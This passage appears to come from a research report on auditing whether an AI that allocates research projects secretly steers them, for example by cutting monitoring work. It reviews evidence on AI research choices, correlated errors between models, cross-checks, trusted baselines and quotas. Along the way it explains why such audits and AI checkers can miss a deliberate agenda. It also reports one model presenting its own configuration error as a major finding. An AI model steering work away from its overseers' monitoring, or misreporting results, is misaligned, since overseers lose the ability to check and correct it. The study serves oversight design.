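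Low matching could mean that the models had found good ideas that people overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had eleven experienced reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. On expected success, proposals that matched no human paper trailed by 26 points, while those that did match one trailed by 15. This suggests that most of the unmatched ideas were weaker, though some proposals scored better than published papers.

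The blinding was imperfect. Reviewers judged 86% of the AI proposals to be AI-generated, so prejudice against AI work could have lowered the proposals' scores. They also judged 39% of the human papers to be AI-generated. The human papers had an advantage because most projects that failed early never became papers. Even if the AI proposals really are weaker, poor judgement could explain an unusual portfolio without any agenda steering.

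### Choosing and running experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a later step, in which the problem is fixed and the researcher decides which experiments to run. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, and a separate AI coder did the programming in every run. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same coder and limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

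Each model's score was its "compute multiplier". A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A single model's multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks.

Because the AI's abilities are uneven, a human allocation is a poor guide to how a harmless AI would divide its compute. If the AI can make the same progress on monitoring with half the compute, it might halve monitoring's share and spend the rest elsewhere, or it might expand monitoring because each hour of work there now produces more. Both responses are reasonable, so the auditor can't infer from the AI's efficiency whether a harmless AI would spend more or less on monitoring than humans would.

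The AI models also had different habits from the experts. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, so an auditor who counted experiments or cancellations would see a difference between the model and the experts that has nothing to do with goals.

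TasteVal also shows that human choices do not provide a single standard. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label the final submissions by originality. Among the human submissions, 72% combined existing components without changing them much, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% altered a component. Chen and colleagues had put only 5.1% of human papers in their combining category. The definitions differ, but so do the researchers' circumstances. An expert with 40 hours of computing has good reason to assemble known parts, which the author of a conference paper has good reason to avoid. An auditor has to decide which of these groups the AI should resemble.

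Models do worse when the work is less tidy. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

An earlier round of the test fits the pattern in IdeaTaste. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could propose promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models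 it was testing. In an automated portfolio, a mistake like this could make a promising branch look hopeless, and the AI might move its effort elsewhere in good faith.

Inventing a method appears harder than choosing experiments efficiently. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as a published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. A harmless AI that recognised this weakness might reasonably avoid branches that depend on new methods.

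### Whether AI makes research narrower

The evidence so far is too mixed to show that AI systems consistently narrow research in the same way, so an auditor cannot yet correct the human baseline for such an effect.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, describe how suggestions that look sensible individually can be repetitive as a set. They gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one future project for each. The 24 suggestions contained 22 distinct ideas. Within each of two pairs of researchers, the suggestions were nearly the same, and all four were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The repetition was mild, but it appeared in only 24 requests.

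The software around a model can reduce the overlap. In a larger test with 95 researchers, Xu and colleagues built detailed profiles, generated several candidate suggestions for each person and penalised those that resembled ones already chosen. The average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour was 0.61, down from 0.70 when the model was asked once from a brief profile. Two organisations using the same model could therefore get different portfolios if only one added steps like these.

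According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), a much larger trial, with 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories, also found AI work less original than human work. The agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

The results differ when people choose the question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used data that 73 human teams had analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the same question. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex tried 18, compared with an average of 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code's were considerably more diverse. Both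 agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones, although Claude Code found significant positive effects much less often (in about 4% of its models, compared with 19% for people).

The diversity of methods that Alizadeh and colleagues found is compatible with the narrow choice of tasks in IdeaTaste, because an AI can choose from a narrow range of topics and still study them in many ways. A portfolio audit mostly examines the choice of topics, so diverse methods offer little reassurance about that choice.

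Their other experiments show that an AI's conclusions can depend heavily on its instructions. When they gave the agents the persona of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents changed their methods but reached similar estimates and verdicts. When they explicitly told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring support rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. An AI could discourage work on a branch in the same way, by interpreting accurate numbers too pessimistically. An organisation's own prompt could also cause this by accident, so the auditor needs a record of the instructions as well as the choices.

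### Why a human baseline would accuse every AI

If an auditor treated bridging motivations as a warning sign of steering, the figures from Chen and colleagues imply that a sample of 20 human ideas would contain two or three. A rule that flagged samples with six or more would wrongly flag about 3% of human samples. It would also flag about 96% of samples from the AI model with the lowest rate of bridging, and even more from the other models. The auditor would learn only that the ideas came from an AI, which was already known.

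A larger sample makes false flags more likely. Suppose people would give monitoring 12% of all projects and a harmless AI would give it 11%. If the auditor treats 12% as the exact baseline and flags any z-score beyond 1.96, the harmless AI has about a 15% chance of being flagged with 1,000 projects, 88% with 10,000, and nearly 100% with 100,000. Sampling error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but the difference stays at one percentage point, so with enough projects the test will flag any AI that differs from people at all.

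The auditor can prevent these false alarms by treating the usual gap between people and harmless AI systems as part of the forecast error, but the test then loses most of its power. If the gap is typically 5 percentage points, the smallest cut the auditor can reliably detect in 1,000 projects is about 14 points. The whole monitoring branch is only 12% of the portfolio, so the test would not reliably detect a cut even if the AI eliminated the branch.

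Another option is to measure the usual gap in fields where the AI has no reason to steer, and subtract it from the gap in monitoring research. This assumes that the gap is similar across fields, but it was not for the models that Chen and colleagues tested. In machine learning, 73.8% of Qwen3-8B's ideas had bridging motivations, compared with 14.0% for people, a gap of about 60 points. In the *Nature Communications* sample, the figures were 24.3% and 10.2%, a gap of about 14 points. An auditor who subtracted the *Nature Communications* gap from the machine learning gap would still have about 46 points unexplained.

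Human choices still help auditors decide which branches to examine, since a person can ask why a branch is much smaller than expected without accusing the AI of anything. But they are a poor basis for an accusation because, like forecasts, they don't solve the identification problem.

### Weaker models as the baseline

The auditor could instead take the baseline from AI models that the organisation already trusts, usually older or weaker ones that seem incapable of pursuing a hidden goal. These models may share many of the habits that distinguish AI systems from people, so the auditor would no longer treat those habits as suspicious.

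The label counts that Chen and colleagues published suggest that comparing a model with another model, instead of with people, would remove most of the gap in motivations but less of the gap in methods. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different developers, differ from each other by a TVD of 0.075 on motivations and 0.16 on methods. Qwen3-8B differs from people by 0.38 on motivations and 0.37 on methods, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 0.40 and 0.25.

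What remains is still large compared with the steering that the auditor wants to find. The 30 missing monitoring projects correspond to a TVD of 0.03. Motivations aren't branches, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale, but much smaller changes than swapping the model can have an effect of that size:

| Change | TVD between the motivations before and after |
|---|---|
| Reworded prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.03 |
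| Reworded prompt, Qwen3-8B | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced by Qwen3-8B | 0.075 |
| Extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B | at least 0.21 |

The last figure is a minimum because it counts only the rise in bridging, from 49.7% to 71.1% of ideas. Both percentages came from the same model, with only the extended reasoning setting changed. An organisation that turned on extended reasoning for its main AI but not for the cheaper model used as a comparison could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a hidden agenda.

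Differences in ability also complicate these comparisons. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, older models such as o1 typically found one workable solution and then adjusted its numerical settings, while stronger models more often combined or modified methods. A baseline portfolio built from a weaker model's choices would contain many small adjustments, and a harmless stronger model would appear to neglect them.

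Refusals can create a similar gap. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, while the other models in the study attempted all of them. An auditor using an older model as the baseline would see a stronger AI abandon that whole line of work, perhaps only because its developer had trained it to be more cautious.

With several trusted models of increasing ability, the auditor could try to extrapolate from their choices to those expected of the AI under audit. That requires a steady trend, but the compute multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months afterwards. Over nine months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 at the older rate and eight at the newer one. An auditor who made the forecast just before the change would have compared the new AI with a hypothetical one that was much weaker. Allocation may not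 follow the same curve as efficiency, and nobody has measured how it changes with ability.

The auditor also can't simply pick the trusted model that most resembles people. Zhong and colleagues found that models from before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on idea matching, compared with 14% for newer ones, mainly because of Llama 4 Scout, which matched more human ideas than any other model. But the reviewers gave Llama's proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. If the auditor used Llama as the baseline, a better researcher would look suspicious for having better ideas.

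The comparison would be fairer if the reference model had the same ability, instructions, reasoning settings and information as the AI under audit. But if the organisation suspects its strongest AI because of its abilities, it has nearly as much reason to suspect an equally able reference model.

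## Cross-checks between separately trained AI researchers

A cross-check compares the choices of several separately trained AI systems, so the organisation does not need a trusted reference model. The method can work even if every system is under suspicion, as long as they do not all share the same hidden goal.

### How a cross-check works

The auditor first writes a briefing that contains everything the main AI knew when it chose, including last week's results and the organisation's own goals. Each system reads the briefing and ranks the ten branches, or divides 1,000 projects among them, without seeing the other systems' answers, which it could copy. Each system should also answer several times, with the branches in a different order and the briefing in different words. If one system gives monitoring 70 projects in one answer and 100 in another, a gap of 30 between two systems is weak evidence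 that they disagree.

Suppose the developer's AI assigns 70 projects to monitoring, while two other systems assign 98 and 104. The auditor asks all three for reasons and testable predictions, as they would after a surprising forecast. The developer's AI might have found a flaw in a pilot study that the other two missed.

If the briefing supports only one right allocation, at least one of two systems that disagree must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A two-to-one majority is weak evidence, since the two may have made the same mistake for the same reason. If several allocations are equally sensible, a modest disagreement needn't involve a mistake. Agreement is just as ambiguous, because three systems that all give monitoring 70 projects may be about right or may all be biased in the same direction.

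Monitoring research is a hard case for cross-checks because AI systems with quite different goals could all have a reason to delay it, and could do so without communicating. They would have less reason to agree on what to fund instead. If three systems each move projects from monitoring to a different branch, an auditor might treat that as a possible sign of steering, though innocent differences in taste could produce the same pattern.

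### Two models that favour different topics

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, found a disagreement between two models that illustrates the problem. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals on the four-point scale the UK uses to assess university research. Each model scored every article five times, and Thelwall averaged the five scores. He then looked for words that were more common in articles that one model rated higher relative to the other.

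GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma to machine learning and randomised trials. The word "virus" appeared in 7.6% of the half of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B favoured relative to Gemma, and in 4.6% of the other half. "Learning" appeared in 2.0% and 4.2% respectively. Both models had applied the same criteria to the same articles, so at least one of them must be biased about some topics. Thelwall couldn't determine which, because he had no expert scores for these articles.

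Neither model has a known agenda, but a laboratory that used them to cross-check each other's funding choices would still find a systematic gap on virus research and would have to spend time investigating it.

Each model's scores also depended on how much of an article it read. Gemma scored soil research relatively higher when it read the full article instead of only the title and abstract, while both models scored articles about patients relatively lower. An auditor who gave one system full project reports and another only summaries could accidentally create a disagreement between them.

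Scoring patterns that the two models share are easier to miss. Both tended to give high scores to work on genes, cells and viruses, and low scores to studies that used questionnaires or took place in hospitals. The journals' average scores correlated at 0.93 or more across both models and both kinds of input. Human experts also tend to give lower scores to some of the questionnaire and hospital studies, so the low scores may be fair. But a cross-check between these two models could not show whether they are, because both models score such studies low.

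### Eleven models with the same lean

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports that models share a bias toward AI itself. The study tested 11 models from nine developers. Four were closed: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Anyone can download the other seven: Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Granite 4.1 30B.

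The researchers first asked each model 100 questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. None of the questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place (its average rank when listed was 1.23). The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% to 86% depending on the model.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this "prominence" rather than bias, because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear. AI may be the best thing to study at the moment. The questions also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and this wording seems to make models recommend AI more often. A portfolio auditor faces the same difficulty when three systems all rank chips first.

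To test for bias, the researchers compared the models' salary predictions with the salaries recorded for 2,004 US jobs. Half were AI jobs, which were matched with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 to 18.9 points. In another test, on 495 pairs of jobs, replacing an ordinary job title with the matching AI title and changing nothing else raised the predicted salary by 10%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

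One weakness of the salary result is that the recorded figure is the standard or "prevailing" wage for each job, which can differ from what the employer pays. If AI jobs tend to pay further above that standard than other jobs do, part of the gap could reflect real pay. A third experiment avoids this problem by asking for the number of degrees and other credentials that university programmes awarded. Relative to the actual numbers, the models' estimates were about 28% higher for AI programmes than for matched programmes in other areas of computing.

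Comparing the 11 models with one another would have shown only that some leaned further than others. Outside records were needed to show that they all leaned too far, and no such record exists for how many monitoring projects a portfolio should include. The title swap may be more useful to an auditor because it does not require knowing the right answer. The auditor could describe the same project once as a tool for monitoring AI and once as a tool for testing ordinary software, with identical costs and expected results. A system that consistently ranked the project lower under the monitoring label would be reacting to the label. That could still be an innocent skew from its training data, but the auditor could detect it even if the other systems shared it.

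### How often models make the same mistakes

Agreement between systems is more reassuring if they usually make different mistakes. Two studies from 2025 began to measure this on a large scale.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

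A third test is closer to ranking research branches because the models made graded judgements. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated some of the pairs by hand and treated those ratings as correct. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview their top-ranked quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. Still, a branch of research that most models underrate could similarly go unfunded at many organisations, even if each used a different AI.

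The other early study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models make more similar mistakes as they improve, using 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. They adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Models in the more accurate groups still made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. They also found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, so another AI may be poorly suited to settling a disagreement between two systems.

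The models in both studies are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a research plan. But if mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, the figures for current systems could well be worse.

### How many independent opinions three systems provide

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model's error on a question was its predicted probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77.

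A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent opinions. Averaging the answers of several forecasters reduces the error because some of their mistakes cancel out. If k forecasters have equally large errors with an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single forecaster. For n independent forecasters it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives:

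effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 have an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would barely help, since the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.3 here.

An auditor might use the average answer of three systems as the benign baseline. Suppose each system's estimate of the right share for monitoring is typically off by 3 percentage points. The average would typically be off by 1.7 points if their errors were independent, but by 2.8 points at a correlation of 0.77. In the earlier example with a 12% branch and 1,000 projects, the smallest cut the auditor could reliably detect with one forecaster was about 9 points. Using three systems would lower it to about 5.6 points if their errors were independent, but only to about 8.2 points at a correlation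 of 0.77.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common, because part of it comes from the events themselves. If a war breaks out that nobody expected, every forecaster's error goes in the same direction. Two forecasters who knew nothing about the events and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from other research and may not be comparable. The models do seem to share at least one real bias, since all three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

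Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured independence directly on a different task and also found few independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 items, the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people would carry as much as four to six independent votes.

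All nine models agreed on 319 of the items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. Many of the items were ambiguous, and the majority of people may also have been wrong on some of them. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46. This is inconvenient for a cross-check, because an organisation would normally want its AI systems to reason at length before choosing research projects.

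### What a second checker catches

An auditor could also use other AI systems as checkers, which read the main AI's allocation and object if it looks wrong. Two checkers are useful if one notices what the other misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both miss the same thing. If the checkers miss shares p and q of the cases, and their misses have a correlation of r, then:

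share that both miss = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose each checker misses 30% of steered portfolios. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same steered portfolio 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. If their misses correlate at 0.77, this rises to 0.09 + 0.77 × 0.21, or about 25%. For every 100 steered portfolios, an independent second checker would catch 21 of the 30 that the first misses, while a correlated one would catch about five.

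| Correlation between errors | Effective number of opinions from three systems | Most that any number of systems could provide | Cases missed by two checkers that each miss 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | no limit | 9% |
| 0.26 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 14% |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 17% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 25% |

Nobody has measured how often AI checkers miss steered portfolios, so the 30% is illustrative, and the correlation for that task could fall inside or outside the table's range.

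Accuracy can matter more than independence. If two checkers each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.77, they would both miss about 8% of cases. Two independent checkers that each miss 30% would both miss 9%. An auditor should therefore hesitate before replacing a good checker with a worse one just because it differs more from the other checker.

Experiments in the same study, from November 2026, support this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families on true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With the first, two models' errors correlated at 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower across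 families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With the second, the correlation was 0.42 within a family and 0.35 across families, while the share that both accepted was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. About half of the shared errors would be expected by chance, given how often the models were wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. In a cross-check, the auditor could ask each system whether monitoring deserves more projects than chips and, in a separate conversation, whether chips deserve more than monitoring. A system that says yes to both has contradicted itself, and if two systems do so, they must share an error. When the researchers applied this check to the models' written answers and corrected for a general tendency to say yes, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test.

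This check would probably miss a deliberate agenda. A system that always ranks chips above monitoring gives consistent answers, whether it is pursuing an agenda or the ranking is correct. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data of this kind is enough to distinguish the two cases.

### When similar habits help

Correlated errors make averaging less useful, but they help an auditor compare two systems. If the systems share nearly the same harmless habits, subtracting one's allocation from the other's cancels those habits out and makes a cut by only one system easier to see.

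Suppose again that each harmless system typically misses the right share for monitoring by 3 points. If their errors are independent, the gap between two harmless systems is typically 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. If their errors correlate at 0.77, the gap is typically 3 × √(2 × 0.23), or 2.0 points. If one system then cuts monitoring by 5 points, the cut is 1.2 times the usual gap between independent systems and 2.5 times the usual gap between correlated ones, leaving aside sampling error. Only the second figure exceeds the conventional threshold of 1.96.

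The ideal partner for a cross-check would therefore have the same innocent habits as the developer's AI but none of its hidden goals. Error correlations do not show whether a system fits, because they come from ordinary mistakes. Two systems might make nearly the same mistakes in chemistry when only one has the goal of delaying monitoring, or quite different mistakes when both do.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

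Most of these tests offer a fixed set of answers, whereas an AI that plans research has to think of the options itself. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models also converge when a question has no single right answer. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses reportedly formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

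Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected new metaphors from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and reanalysed responses from 43 of the models in the original research. Among those 43, the river appeared in 90% of the metaphors and weaving in 3%. The other answers were scattered across many rarer images. Two groups is therefore a poor description of the responses, which were, if anything, more concentrated on one idea than two equal groups would be.

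Their more important objection is that the original paper judged similarity against too low a baseline. The paper used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are, and it treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which typically scored about 0.11. Almost any two answers to the same question would look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original paper, about 61% of all same-question pairs did, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

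The original paper also had no human answers for comparison. People have described time as a river for thousands of years, so human writers might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence fails to establish the hivemind, but they leave open whether it is real. An auditor who compares research proposals with the same kind of software should expect quite different proposals to look similar simply because they answer the same briefing.

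*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the similarity scores by asking for a single word. Parikh gave 105 models from more than 20 laboratories 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word. For 20 of the categories, there are records of the first examples American students gave. On average, the most common answer in these categories made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named "oak" first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories.

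The comparison is rough because the students were tested around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. Naming a tree also doesn't require any judgement about what is worth doing. But the models' second choices were similar too. When a model didn't give "ketchup" as a condiment, it gave "mustard" 91% of the time. If research ideas follow a similar pattern, asking several systems for alternatives to an obvious project may produce the same one repeatedly.

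Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for originality reduced the share of metaphors that used the most common idea from 48% to about 34%, excluding answers they couldn't classify, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. An auditor could use such prompts to get more varied proposals from the same systems, but this would not make the systems' judgements more independent.

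### What "separately trained" would have to mean

Two versions of the same model are a poor cross-check if the hidden goal arose before the versions split. Fully separate models would have different developers, training data and base models (a base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, before the developer turns it into an assistant). Full separation would also rule out distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The evidence is stronger for some of these four conditions than for others.

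Using models from different developers does surprisingly little to reduce shared ordinary mistakes. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared a wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek.

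Cross-checking with a different developer's model may still help, because that model is less likely to share a goal that someone planted or that training created by accident, even if the two models make similar mistakes in other subjects. None of these studies tested this.

The base model matters somewhat more, at least on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture raised the rate of shared wrong answers by 7.6 points. But when Parikh compared two versions of DeepSeek's V3 that descend from the same base, their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Much of that difference came from the newer version choosing more randomly, and it shrank when both models had to give their most likely answer. An auditor who asks each system only once could therefore mistake random variation for independence.

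No study here isolates the effect of training data, though it is the most obvious explanation for the models' similar answers, since all the large models learn from much of the same internet text. Spiro lists shared data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes of the correlated forecasts, without separating them. Parikh's tests on open models suggest that data and fine-tuning both contribute. The base models already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. In models with published intermediate versions, the largest move towards the common answers came during fine-tuning on example responses. In OLMo 3.1 32B, that step raised the share of common answers from 23% to 54%.

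The effect of distillation is unknown. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, so they did not measure it. A developer can train on a competitor's outputs without announcing it. Kim and colleagues found two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the models. An auditor who relied on company names would have treated the two as independent.

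Accuracy was the best predictor of shared mistakes on Helm, and training models separately does not remove this effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared a wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often, about six times the effect of coming from the same company. An organisation that wants checkers able to judge advanced research will therefore be choosing from the models most likely to share mistakes.

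Measuring the overlap in models' errors is safer than inferring it from their origins. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the subject. An auditor can give candidate systems questions with known answers, on subjects close to the research in dispute, and choose a pair that is accurate and rarely wrong together. The pair could still share a goal such as delaying monitoring, because answering those questions correctly would not interfere with it.

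## Observational studies of agendas set by people

Forecasts, human comparisons and cross-checks are all ways to estimate what a harmless AI would have chosen. An organisation can partly avoid the need for this estimate by writing down what it wants. If managers ask for 120 monitoring projects and the AI starts 90, the auditor can tell that it fell 30 short of its instructions without knowing what a harmless AI would have done, but still has to find out why.

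People can use an agenda like this as a limit or as a written standard. With a limit, software blocks any plan that departs from the agenda until a person approves an exception. With a standard, the AI chooses freely and an auditor compares its choices with the agenda. A limit can prevent a cut to monitoring that an auditor would only discover afterwards, but it also hides the AI's preferences. An AI that must start 120 monitoring projects will start 120 whether or not it would delay the technology if it could choose.

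The closest evidence on either method comes from human institutions, where funders have long set goals and let researchers choose the work. Nearly all of it is observational, based on comparisons of existing records rather than randomly assigned agendas, so other causes are hard to rule out.

### Quotas, a free share and written reasons

Suppose the developer's managers give each of the ten branches a quota, or minimum number of projects. The quotas add up to 850 of the quarter's 1,000 projects. The AI can place the other 150, the free share, in any branch. It must give a written reason if a branch falls below its quota or exceeds it by more than 50 projects.

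| Branch | Quota | AI's plan | Difference | Reason required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | 120 | 90 | −30 | Yes |
| Training methods | 100 | 130 | +30 | No |
| Interpretability | 90 | 90 | 0 | No |
| Safety testing | 90 | 92 | +2 | No |
| Chips | 90 | 150 | +60 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 80 | 85 | +5 | No |
| Training data | 80 | 90 | +10 | No |
| Software infrastructure | 80 | 95 | +15 | No |
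| Robotics | 60 | 60 | 0 | No |
| Drug discovery | 60 | 118 | +58 | Yes |
| Total | 850 | 1,000 | +150 | |

The AI has placed 180 projects above the quotas, including the 150 free ones and 30 that it took from monitoring. If the quotas are limits, the plan cannot start until the AI restores the 30 projects or a person accepts its reason for cutting them. If they are only a standard, the plan goes ahead and the auditor investigates the three branches that need reasons.

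Monitoring also gets none of the free share. This could be a sign of steering, but a harmless AI might do the same because monitoring already has the largest quota. The free projects therefore have the same identification problem. The quotas do limit the damage, because however strongly the AI prefers chips, it can move only 150 projects there without someone's permission.

Compute and staff time need quotas too. Even then, managers would control the topic of the work more than the approach. When Zhong and colleagues assigned agents to human research topics, the agents still missed most of the concrete approaches that people took.

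### A research quota and an audit at the NIH

In the early 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) informally agreed with Congress to spend about 10% of its budget on AIDS, a quota it kept for more than 20 years. This came to $3 billion in 2015. According to Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research*, the need to spend this money every year led some NIH institutes to stretch the definition of HIV research and others to relax their quality standards. An AI with a monitoring quota could similarly relabel ordinary software tests as monitoring work.

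The NIH dropped the quota in December 2015, after it had begun to audit AIDS spending against written priorities. *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* (Eisinger, 2015) describes these priorities. Vaccines, better treatments and research towards a cure were high priorities, for example, while a study of malaria with no HIV component was a low one. The Office of AIDS Research then reviewed the projects due for renewal. Of 832 grants to outside researchers, 242 (29%) were low priority, worth $65 million, or 16% of the money. Of the 56 projects that the NIH ran itself, 26 were low priority. Some of the outside researchers hadn't known that AIDS money was paying for their work, so administrators may often have applied the AIDS label.

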